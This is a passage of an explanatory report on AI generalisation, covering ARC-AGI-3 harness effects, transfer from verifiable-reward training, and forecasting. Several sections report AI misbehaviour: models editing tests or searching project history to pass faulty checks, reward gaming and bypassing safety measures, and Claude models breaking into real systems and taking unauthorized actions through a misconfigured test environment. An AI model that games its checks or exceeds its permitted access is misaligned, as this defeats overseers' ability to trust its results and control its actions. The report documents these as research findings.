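|---|---|---|
| **Always say "shirt"** | At once in 60% of cases, never in the other 40% | Grows by 0.4 with every guess allowed |
| **Say "shirt" 55% of the time, at random** | Eventually | 0.98 |
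| **Say "shirt", then switch if wrong** | Within two guesses | 0.4 |

If an episode allows ten guesses, the agent that always answers "shirt" makes four wrong guesses on average, ten times as many as the agent that switches. The random policy in the middle row is the best an agent without memory can do. Ghosh and colleagues show that such an agent should choose each answer in proportion to the square root of its probability. Here, √0.6 and √0.4 give shares of about 55 and 45 per cent.

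Researchers trained three agents on a standard set of clothing images. Two of them did better on new pictures than the third, an ordinary agent: one ruled out answers it had already got wrong, and the other guessed at random after its first mistake. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, so their training scores could not be used to choose between them.

### How a visible state becomes hidden

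After limited training on the clothing task, many rules for labelling pictures fit everything the agent has seen, even though the picture determines the right answer. Ghosh and colleagues treat the true rule as hidden state, so the task becomes a POMDP, in which the agent has to act on a belief about what it can't observe. They call this an *epistemic POMDP* because the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge.

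Each episode of this imaginary task takes place in a single environment, drawn from those that fit the training data according to the probabilities the agent assigns them. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. If its probabilities are accurate, the average reward in this task equals the agent's expected reward in new conditions. The best policy usually needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in.

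The policy that works best in new conditions may also look inferior everywhere in training. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always works if the robot reads it correctly. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so it stops looking through windows. If it reads only 80 per cent of new maps correctly, it would succeed more often in new zoos by looking through windows instead.

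With enough training zoos, the robot could learn to read almost any map. Until then, adding randomness to its policy is not a reliable substitute, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the robot is. It should walk straight to the exit in a familiar sort of maze, but might do better to wander in a strange one. Common training methods that encourage randomness don't adjust for this difference, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that they can perform arbitrarily badly.

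### Results on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tested a practical method on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. An agent trains on 200 levels of a game, then plays new ones. The researchers trained four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels, and penalised each for deviating from a combination of all four. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours, so it still allows several actions when they disagree.

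The researchers chose four games on which earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than on training levels. Their method beat PPO, a standard method, on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO got worse at new mazes as training went on and finished below the random policy it had started with. The new method avoided this decline.

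Training several policies without the penalty also helped, but less. The method is a crude approximation, since four policies can represent only a few of the environments that fit the training levels. Its derivation assumes policies without memory, so it better explains how an agent can hedge its choices than how it can learn by elimination.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about distribution shifts caused by interventions, such as fixing one variable or changing how it responds to others. If an agent comes close to the best possible reward under a large enough set of these shifts, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. The agent must therefore contain the information in that model in some form.

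An agent's choices reveal its model of the world. Suppose a perfect agent bets each day on whether a machine will break down, earning one point for each correct bet. We tell it that a saboteur will break the machine on a randomly chosen share q of days, and we vary q. If the machine's ordinary chance of breaking down is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p, and the agent switches its bet to "breakdown" when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. We then repeat the test, adding that somebody has oiled the bearing. If the agent now switches at q = 0.444, oiling lowers p to 0.1.

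An imperfect agent's choices yield a less exact model. If the agent can lose up to 0.05 points per bet compared with the best choice, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.34 and q = 0.41, so its choices would imply a p between about 0.16 and 0.24.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must be told which shift has occurred, as in the example. Its decision must not affect the facts that determine its reward, which is true of betting on a breakdown but not of making a repair. The best decision must depend on the environment, since an agent that should always do the same thing reveals nothing by its choices. The shifts must cover every variable that affects the reward, and even then the result holds only for almost all environments.

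In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment, provided they can see the whole state and reach a wide range of goals that take several steps. Neither theorem shows that an agent contains a separate model that a researcher could find and read, or how the agent could learn one. But the causal hierarchy theorem implies that records alone are not enough to learn such a model, so an agent that copes with such shifts also needs experiments or reliable assumptions about causes.

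### Games without instructions

Most benchmarks specify the task. *ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026, puts agents in small turn-based games without giving them the rules or goals. An agent must try actions to see what they do, work out what counts as winning, and make a plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions, while the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

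The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divides it by the number the AI used, and squares the result. If the person took ten actions, an AI that takes 100 scores 1 per cent, and one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent. An AI gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more.

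| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March** | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's standard | 0.50% |
| **July** | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's standard | 7.8% |
| **July** | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's standard | 30.2% |
| **September** | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard | 62.7% |
| **September** | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model can retain. The March figure comes from ARC Prize's revised launch results. The original results put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37 per cent.

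ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The models sometimes abandoned a correct idea about the game or kept a wrong one. They also correctly identified what an action did on one part of the screen but drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked.

Astra was far better at this. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

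### Why the harness mattered so much

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models did so badly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

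OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on these games.

This is roughly what the epistemic POMDP predicts. An agent in an unfamiliar game needs to remember what it has tried and what it concluded, and a harness that deletes its conclusions makes it more like the guesser without memory. The model could learn the games better than its official score suggested.

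ARC Prize's September tests of Astra support the same conclusion. The standard harness now let a model carry forward notes it chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserved its reasoning between moves and compacted long records. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", well above its best result with the standard harness. The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

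Comparing models on these figures can be misleading. Some reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, still about eight times Sol's score. Sol might have scored much more than 7.8 per cent on the hidden games if ARC Prize had tested it with the adapter.

A harness can also contain the solution. The Decoder reported that, at the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a harness people had written for that game, and zero on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports them along with the cost. The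 adapter's memory features meet that standard, so the 99.9 per cent is reasonable evidence of what Astra can do as part of a complete system. A score that high also leaves almost no room to measure further progress on these games with the same harness.

### Unfamiliar professional software

Agents were much less successful in a different kind of unfamiliar environment. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) introduced GauntletBench, a set of 100 tasks in five professional web applications that the usual agent benchmarks rarely include. The applications cover video editing, workflow building, 3D modelling, flight analysis and circuit design. The best agent completed 19.1 per cent of the tasks, while people without expert training completed over 80 per cent.

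This result came before Opus 5 and Astra, so it may understate what agents can do now. It also doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the failures, because the tasks depend heavily on vision, including following events in a video and judging shapes in three dimensions, whereas ARC-AGI-3 sends the model each screen as text. An agent that understood a video editor perfectly would still fail if it couldn't see where a scene ended. Giving agents a written description of everything on the screen would help to separate the effects of unfamiliarity from those of poor vision.

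### Exploration or practice at similar games

ARC Prize keeps the test games hidden, which it says makes them impossible to memorise (ARC Prize, 2026). But a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. The test would then involve a smaller distribution shift, and a high score could reflect practice at a particular kind of puzzle. A model that had learned to explore anything unfamiliar could get the same score, so the benchmark alone can't distinguish the two models.

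The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* discusses this possibility. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and has not explained the model's improvement. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with a competitor's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

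In one of Ning's puzzles, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 described the hidden rules correctly before it had made a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern would fit training on similar puzzles, which may explain the weaker result on the less familiar one, but his tests can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by less. He expects models' abilities to spread outwards from benchmarks like this one, as happened in programming, where developers first mastered simple tests and then kept adding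 harder ones.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Practice at similar games would explain knowing the rules before the first move, but it wouldn't easily explain a smaller improvement on private puzzles that Anthropic had no chance to target. Astra's results are also uneven. TNW reports that it scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and did worse on some tests of customer support and long documents. But the index combines many existing skills, so a model could become much better at exploring games without scoring higher on it.

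A developer could provide stronger evidence by training two copies of a model, one with puzzle games and one without, and testing both on ARC-AGI-3 and on unfamiliar software. If the copy without the games did nearly as well, its ability to explore would have come from other training.

Even then, the games would be easier to explore than most of the world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own caution that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so one try is enough to show what an action does in that state. If instead one action worked 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, an agent would have to try each about 48 times before the difference was twice its standard error.

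## Do skills trained on automatically checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Language models get much of their practice from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Developers give a model tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or software bugs with tests, and reward the attempts that pass. Developers also want models to do legal work, manage projects and advise businesses, even though a program can't check the results.

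### One update, step by step

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. Two attempts are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0, so the average score is 0.25. An attempt's *advantage* is its score minus this average, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the size of each attempt's advantage.

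Suppose the model chooses between only two methods and picks the right one 25 per cent of the time. The network gives each method a number, called a logit, and the gap between the two logits determines the probability. At 25 per cent the gap is ln(0.25/0.75), or −1.10. With a step size of 1, the eight attempts raise the right method's logit by 0.19 and lower the other's by the same amount. This narrows the gap to −0.72, so the model now picks the right method about 33 per cent of the time.

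If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all eight 92 per cent of the time. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses DAPO, a common algorithm that discards groups in which every attempt gets the same score and samples others to replace them.

### Which tasks suit this training

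*Verifier's law* is the best-known account of which tasks AI can master this way. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

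Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only marked pass or fail. Most benchmarks don't meet the last condition, but averaging over many problems still gives a graded score. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

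One of Wei's examples does not depend on generalisation. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes and scores many candidate solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. The answer would be valuable even if the search did not improve the system's performance on any other problem.

How easy a task is to check can depend on how much the checker looks for. Wei says any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working. A layperson can see that a photo has uploaded, but not that the site is leaking passwords.

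In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter list of conditions. The learner must be able to start a new attempt from the same position, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each. Two of these conditions are about making attempts, while Wei's list is mostly about checking them.

That difference may help explain why models have been slow to learn to operate ordinary websites and applications. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop. But Dwarkesh Patel points out in his essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them. Patel calls the ability to practise a task at this scale "grindability". By contrast, a thousand copies of a software project, each used for back-to-back ten-minute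 attempts, would allow 144,000 attempts a day.

Developers can get round this by building replicas of popular websites, but that takes a lot of work. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can write accurate replicas. He acknowledges other causes of the slow progress, such as a shortage of good visual training data and the million or so tokens that an hour of video takes up. The case therefore shows that automatic checking isn't enough for rapid progress, but not how much of the delay comes from the difficulty of running many attempts.

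### New problems of the same kind

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) prove a guarantee on how well a model trained on automatically checkable tasks performs on new problems drawn from the same distribution. It resembles the bound for a spam filter, where more candidate rules required more examples. If the change that training made to the model can be stored in C bits, there are at most 2^C possible changes of that size, so a change that takes fewer bits gets a tighter guarantee.

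Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 problems and the evaluators sample many answers to each. If the change to the model fits in 100 bits, then with 95 per cent confidence its accuracy is at most 6.4 percentage points lower on new problems than on the training problems. For a change of 1,000 bits, the limit is 19 points.

Zhu and colleagues got changes this small by first training a model normally, then training a second model to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers. The second model kept 84 to 97 per cent of the first one's performance. In maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the method guaranteed higher accuracy than the original model had.

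The guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of work. To cover a new kind, Zhu and colleagues need labelled examples from the new distribution, and they exclude environments that change between training and use. A model with proven accuracy on database queries could therefore have no guarantee of accuracy on contracts.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement only strengthens answers that a model already produces sometimes, so Yue and colleagues asked in 2025 whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts, sometimes hundreds.

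A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. After training, it solves five of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the others. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 14 or more attempts at each problem, the original model solves more of the ten on average, because the trained model can never solve more than five.

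A group led by Xumeng Wen replied that correct answers can come from bad reasoning. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 256 times would have a 23 per cent chance of getting a given answer right at least once. When the group counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead of the originals. In another reply, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

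These replies weaken the claim that RLVR never adds anything, but Yue and colleagues' finding still matters for transfer. If short training mainly makes existing abilities reliable, a model's results in law or business will depend heavily on what it learned from text before RLVR began. The Nvidia result suggests that longer and more varied training can do more, although that training still used tasks a program could score.

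### From maths to conversation and back

Earlier comparisons changed both the training questions and the scoring method, so nobody could tell which caused a difference. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more directly by varying the two separately. Most runs trained the same four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm.

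The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many school and university subjects, or open-ended requests to a chatbot. The researchers scored answers with either a *verifier*, which compares the final answer with a reference answer, or a reward model, which scores them without one. They then tested every model on both checkable and open-ended tasks. In the table, MATH500 is a maths test and HumanEval is a programming test. The last two columns show how often a language model judge preferred the tested model's answers to those of a reference model.

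| Training prompts and scoring | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No further training** | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| **Maths, verifier** | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| **Maths, reward model** | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| **Many subjects, verifier** | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| **Many subjects, reward model** | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| **Chat, reward model** | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

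Training on chat improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, and training on maths improved programming although the prompts contained almost no code. But in conversation, models trained with a verifier stayed well below the chat-trained model, and another team's model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, did no better. The same pattern appeared in a model with eight billion parameters.

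Yin and colleagues emphasise this asymmetry, but maths training still improved conversation substantially. Maths training with a verifier produced 71 per cent as much improvement as chat training on Arena-Hard and 45 per cent as much on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so part of this gain may come from learning to give complete answers.

The order of training also mattered. Training the chat model further on maths with a verifier lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. Training on maths first and chat second gave the best MATH500 score, 83.2, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

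It's less clear that the maths gains reflect new skill. Training on a thousand chat prompts raised the model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4 and its HumanEval score from 58.5 to 83.5, which suggests that it already had most of the ability it needed. In 2025 Shao and colleagues gave random rewards to an earlier model from the same Qwen family, and its maths score still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing. Yin and colleagues did find that reasoning errors fell as well as formatting errors. Their models also beat the original at every number of attempts up to 32, but the reversals that Yue and colleagues found can take more than 32 attempts to appear.

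The open-ended tests have a different weakness. They are scored by a judge that predicts people's preferences, much like the reward model used to train the chat-trained model, so that model was trained on something close to the test. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge, the ranking stayed the same, but the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9. Neither judge's scores measured whether someone who followed the advice would have succeeded.

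All the tests also asked for a single answer of limited length, and Yin and colleagues leave long tasks with tools to future work. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* suggests that this distinction matters. It discusses a test in which some models, acting as agents, behaved harmfully. Anthropic now largely blames training that used human feedback on conversations but included almost no tool use. This had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful behaviour fell only slightly and then stopped falling. The training failed to transfer good conduct rather than skill, but chatting and acting as an agent look more alike than a maths test and a business.

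### Rewards for work without an answer key

Developers also try to make open-ended work checkable. With *rubric rewards*, an expert or a language model writes a list of requirements for each prompt, and another model marks which ones an answer meets. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for advising emergency care, three for asking about current medicines and one for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last requirements scores 6 out of 9, or 0.67.

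In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues reported that training with rubrics worked better on medical questions than training with a judge that gave a single overall score. Rubrics satisfy Wei's condition that solutions can be ranked. But they reward only what their writers thought to include, so an answer can meet every requirement and still recommend a dangerous dose.

Another approach is to train the verifier, as DeepSeek did for mathematical proofs in 2025. It trained one model to find faults in proofs and a second to check whether those faults were real, then rewarded a third for writing proofs that passed these checks. The resulting system solved enough problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for a gold medal. Proofs suit this method because a verifier can usually find a fault by reading the proof, whereas a business plan may fail because of a competitor it doesn't mention.

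Learned verifiers can also be easy to fool. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues found that several language models used as judges sometimes marked an answer as correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase about solving the problem step by step. Training a model against such a judge would strongly reward these tricks.

Even accurate rewards can make a model's output harder for people to check. Pang and colleagues trained models to describe images and answer questions about them. They had 65 volunteers judge claims about the images, and separated false claims that people easily spotted from those they often missed or were slow to catch. For the smallest model, rewarding correct answers cut easily spotted errors by 53 per cent but hard-to-spot errors by only 23 per cent, so a larger share of the remaining errors was hard to notice. Penalising errors more heavily when people tended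 to miss them increased the reduction in hard-to-spot errors to 36 per cent.

### When the automatic check is wrong

The tests used to check software automatically are often faulty, even though software is supposed to be a model case for automatic checking. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects, and developers used it for over a year to compare their models. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 tasks or 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some models' training data had also included tasks and solutions from the benchmark.

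OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who independently audited the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. Some tests require a piece of code to have a particular name that the programmer isn't given.

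Faults like these can make a model look worse or better than it is. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Faulty checks do more damage in training than in testing. If a checker randomly rejects 10 per cent of right answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, right answers still score 0.8 more on average, so the model learns the same thing, only more slowly. A test that requires a name nobody could guess is worse, because it can reward only cheating. If all eight attempts are honest, they all fail and the model learns nothing from them. If one attempt finds the name by searching the project's history, or edits the test, it scores 0.875 above the group's average, the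 largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

Models get better at gaming their rewards as they improve, and may bypass safety measures if that raises their score, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources.

A faulty environment can also give a model access it should not have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside company's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic paused some of its training after its models acted without authorisation. The pause covered its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments and lasted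 several weeks.

### The case for broad transfer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects transfer to improve as training becomes more varied. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he compared RLVR with early language models. Models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, but GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on a wide range of web pages, began to handle tasks it wasn't trained for. He argued that reinforcement learning is following the same path, from maths competitions to programming and then to many other tasks.

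According to Patel's essay, AI companies hope that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will learn to work on an unclear problem for weeks, notice its mistakes and try something else. It could then learn a new job from the material in its context, without further training. Training would still take far more examples than a person needs, but a company would pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

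The transfer from maths to programming and the recent scores on unfamiliar games fit this view. Amodei himself said his main remaining doubt about the long run, though a small one, concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' own behaviour is evidence against broad transfer. They pay suppliers to build environments that teach AI models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If AI models could soon learn these skills on the job, he argues, this training would be pointless. He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of for every customer, but argues that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to recognise a type of cell on slides prepared in her laboratory's way.

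This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who shared Amodei's view would also build thousands of environments. GPT-2 needed a wide range of text before it generalised, and reinforcement learning might likewise need a wide range of environments. To distinguish the two views, a company would have to leave a whole type of work out of training and then test the model on it.

### Practice that only the world supplies

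In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that more training environments would be enough. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack practice problems for most kinds of work. Programming is an exception because the internet holds vast amounts of actual code, while for most other tasks it holds only descriptions and advice. Training on these, Reed writes, is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

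More efficient learning wouldn't help if the relevant data don't exist. Reed thinks simulation often can't create them either, because success depends on the preferences of customers, voters or rivals, which appear only when those people make choices. A company that tried to improve its models in isolation would raise their scores on its own tests while losing track of whether they were getting better at the work. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

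One objection is that people start new jobs without practising them first, so an AI that learned quickly enough could too. Reed replies that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best. This reply is the least certain step in his argument, because generated card games and puzzles already give researchers unfamiliar problems to test models on. Nobody knows, though, whether these are varied enough to prepare a model for a business.

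Reed's conclusion is also compatible with fast progress. AI companies already have millions of customers, and Patel complains that the companies mostly waste what their models could learn from the work they do for those customers. If the companies found a way to use that work for training, and customers agreed to share it, models could get the practice that Reed considers essential.

### Walking and hammering

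Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, makes a related argument in Understanding AI, starting from robotics. The company Figure trained a virtual robot to walk by trial and error, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and what it learned worked on a real robot without changes. A similar attempt to teach a robot to hammer a nail failed. The floor stays still under a walking robot, but a hammer pushes and slips against the hand in ways that are hard to simulate exactly. If the simulation is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in simulation, a problem engineers call the *sim-to-real gap*.

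Lee compares programming, mathematics and Go to walking, because the training environment follows the same rules as the real task. Most office work is more like hammering, because it involves other people. In GDPval, a test by OpenAI, a model receives documents and produces a new one, such as a spreadsheet of likely errors in a company's orders. The best score rose from 47.6 per cent to over 85 per cent in a year. Lee still doubts that AI will transform law, finance or architecture in 2027 the way it transformed programming in 2026.

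The GDPval scores show that models can get much better at professional documents, which a strict reading of verifier's law might not lead us to expect. They don't refute Lee, because a lawyer also has to learn what a client has left out and persuade the other side. But his argument depends on simulated people staying inaccurate. Language models can already play customers and colleagues in training, and it matters how far their mistakes would mislead an agent that practised on them. For example, an agent trained with simulated customers who forgive every delay would learn that it can be late.

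### A ceiling set by the judge

Toby Ord thinks models may level off at a lower standard on tasks that nobody can check automatically. One reason to expect this is that improvement depends on a judge who can tell better work from worse. Suppose a panel picks the better of two legal arguments 80 per cent of the time when both are mediocre. If the panel can only guess when both are excellent, neither argument scores higher on average, and training no longer improves them. A checker for chess or formal proofs does not have this limit, because it applies the same rules however good the model is.

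Ord also doubts how much extra computing power will help. Patel cites his estimate, inferred from OpenAI's published charts, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to give a boost similar to that between one GPT generation and the next. The estimate was for 2025 methods, so better methods could lower it. The ceiling would also rise if AI helped judges see differences they currently miss, as DeepSeek's fault-finding model did for proofs.

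### Where the predictions differ

All five expect AI to keep improving at programming and mathematics, but they disagree about other work.

| | What mainly limits other work | A distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | Too little variety in training so far | Models will do well at types of work left out of their training, without data from customers |
| **Patel** | Too few cheap attempts, and slow learning from experience | Using computers will improve quickly once AI can copy websites; later, most progress will come from learning on the job |
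| **Reed** | Real problems to practise on | AI that improves itself inside a data centre will gain on tests but not in most outside work, and owners of industry data will gain power |
| **Lee** | Inaccurate simulations of people and the world | Scores on office documents will rise, but AI will not transform most professions by 2028 |
| **Ord** | The judge's ability to recognise better work | Uncheckable work will improve and then level off below the standard that models reach on checkable work |

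Some of the predictions are compatible. Reed and Lee could both be right about 2027, and Patel could be right that learning on the job will later remove the obstacle they describe. In December 2025 he expected AI to take another five to ten years to match people at learning on the job.

As with the unfamiliar games, outsiders can't tell whether a high score in law or finance comes from transfer or from practice on similar tasks, so these scores would do little to settle the dispute between Amodei and the others. Reed's prediction would be easier to test. Researchers could compare two versions of a model after the same amount of automated research, only one of which had also learned from customers' work. If the version without that experience did equally well for new customers, Reed would be wrong that deployment is needed.

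## How well do models predict real events that resolve months or years later?

Forecasts of real events are easy to check once the event has happened, so they could supply some of the real-world practice that Reed thinks AI companies lack. But while weather forecasters get results every day, researchers who predict how children will do at school wait years, and a particular election or war happens only once.

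### Splitting up the error in a forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score forecasts of yes-or-no events. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

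Suppose a forecaster says 90 per cent whenever her instruments give a certain reading, but it rains on only 70 per cent of those days. Her average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than always saying 50 per cent. Suppose also that her instruments can't detect a weather front offshore. A front is there on half of those days, and it then rains 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent on the other days. Her error has three parts:

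| Part of the error | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise that remains even if she knows about the front** | Average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.17 |
| **Missing inputs** | Squared gap between 0.7 and the true chance, 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| **Imperfect learning** | Squared gap between her 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.04 |

After enough days she would learn to say 70 per cent, which would remove the last part and lower her average score to 0.21. A radar that detected the front could lower it to 0.17. She can tell from her existing records that 0.21 is the best score her present instruments allow, but not how much a new instrument would help.

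Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, apply this decomposition to predictions about people's lives. They count both noise and missing inputs as *irreducible error*.

### Weather, where feedback arrives every day

Physical weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Learned models predict the next state of the atmosphere from recent ones. Many train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Forty years of ERA5 data at six-hour intervals contains about 58,000 snapshots of the globe, each with about a million grid points. ERA5 uses a physical model to estimate conditions where there were no instruments, so learned models start from a good estimate of the hidden state.

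With this much data, learned models have overtaken physical ones on most measures. In 2024 Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their model GenCast beat the European centre's main probabilistic system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. That system runs a physical model many times from slightly different starting points and estimates probabilities from the spread of results.

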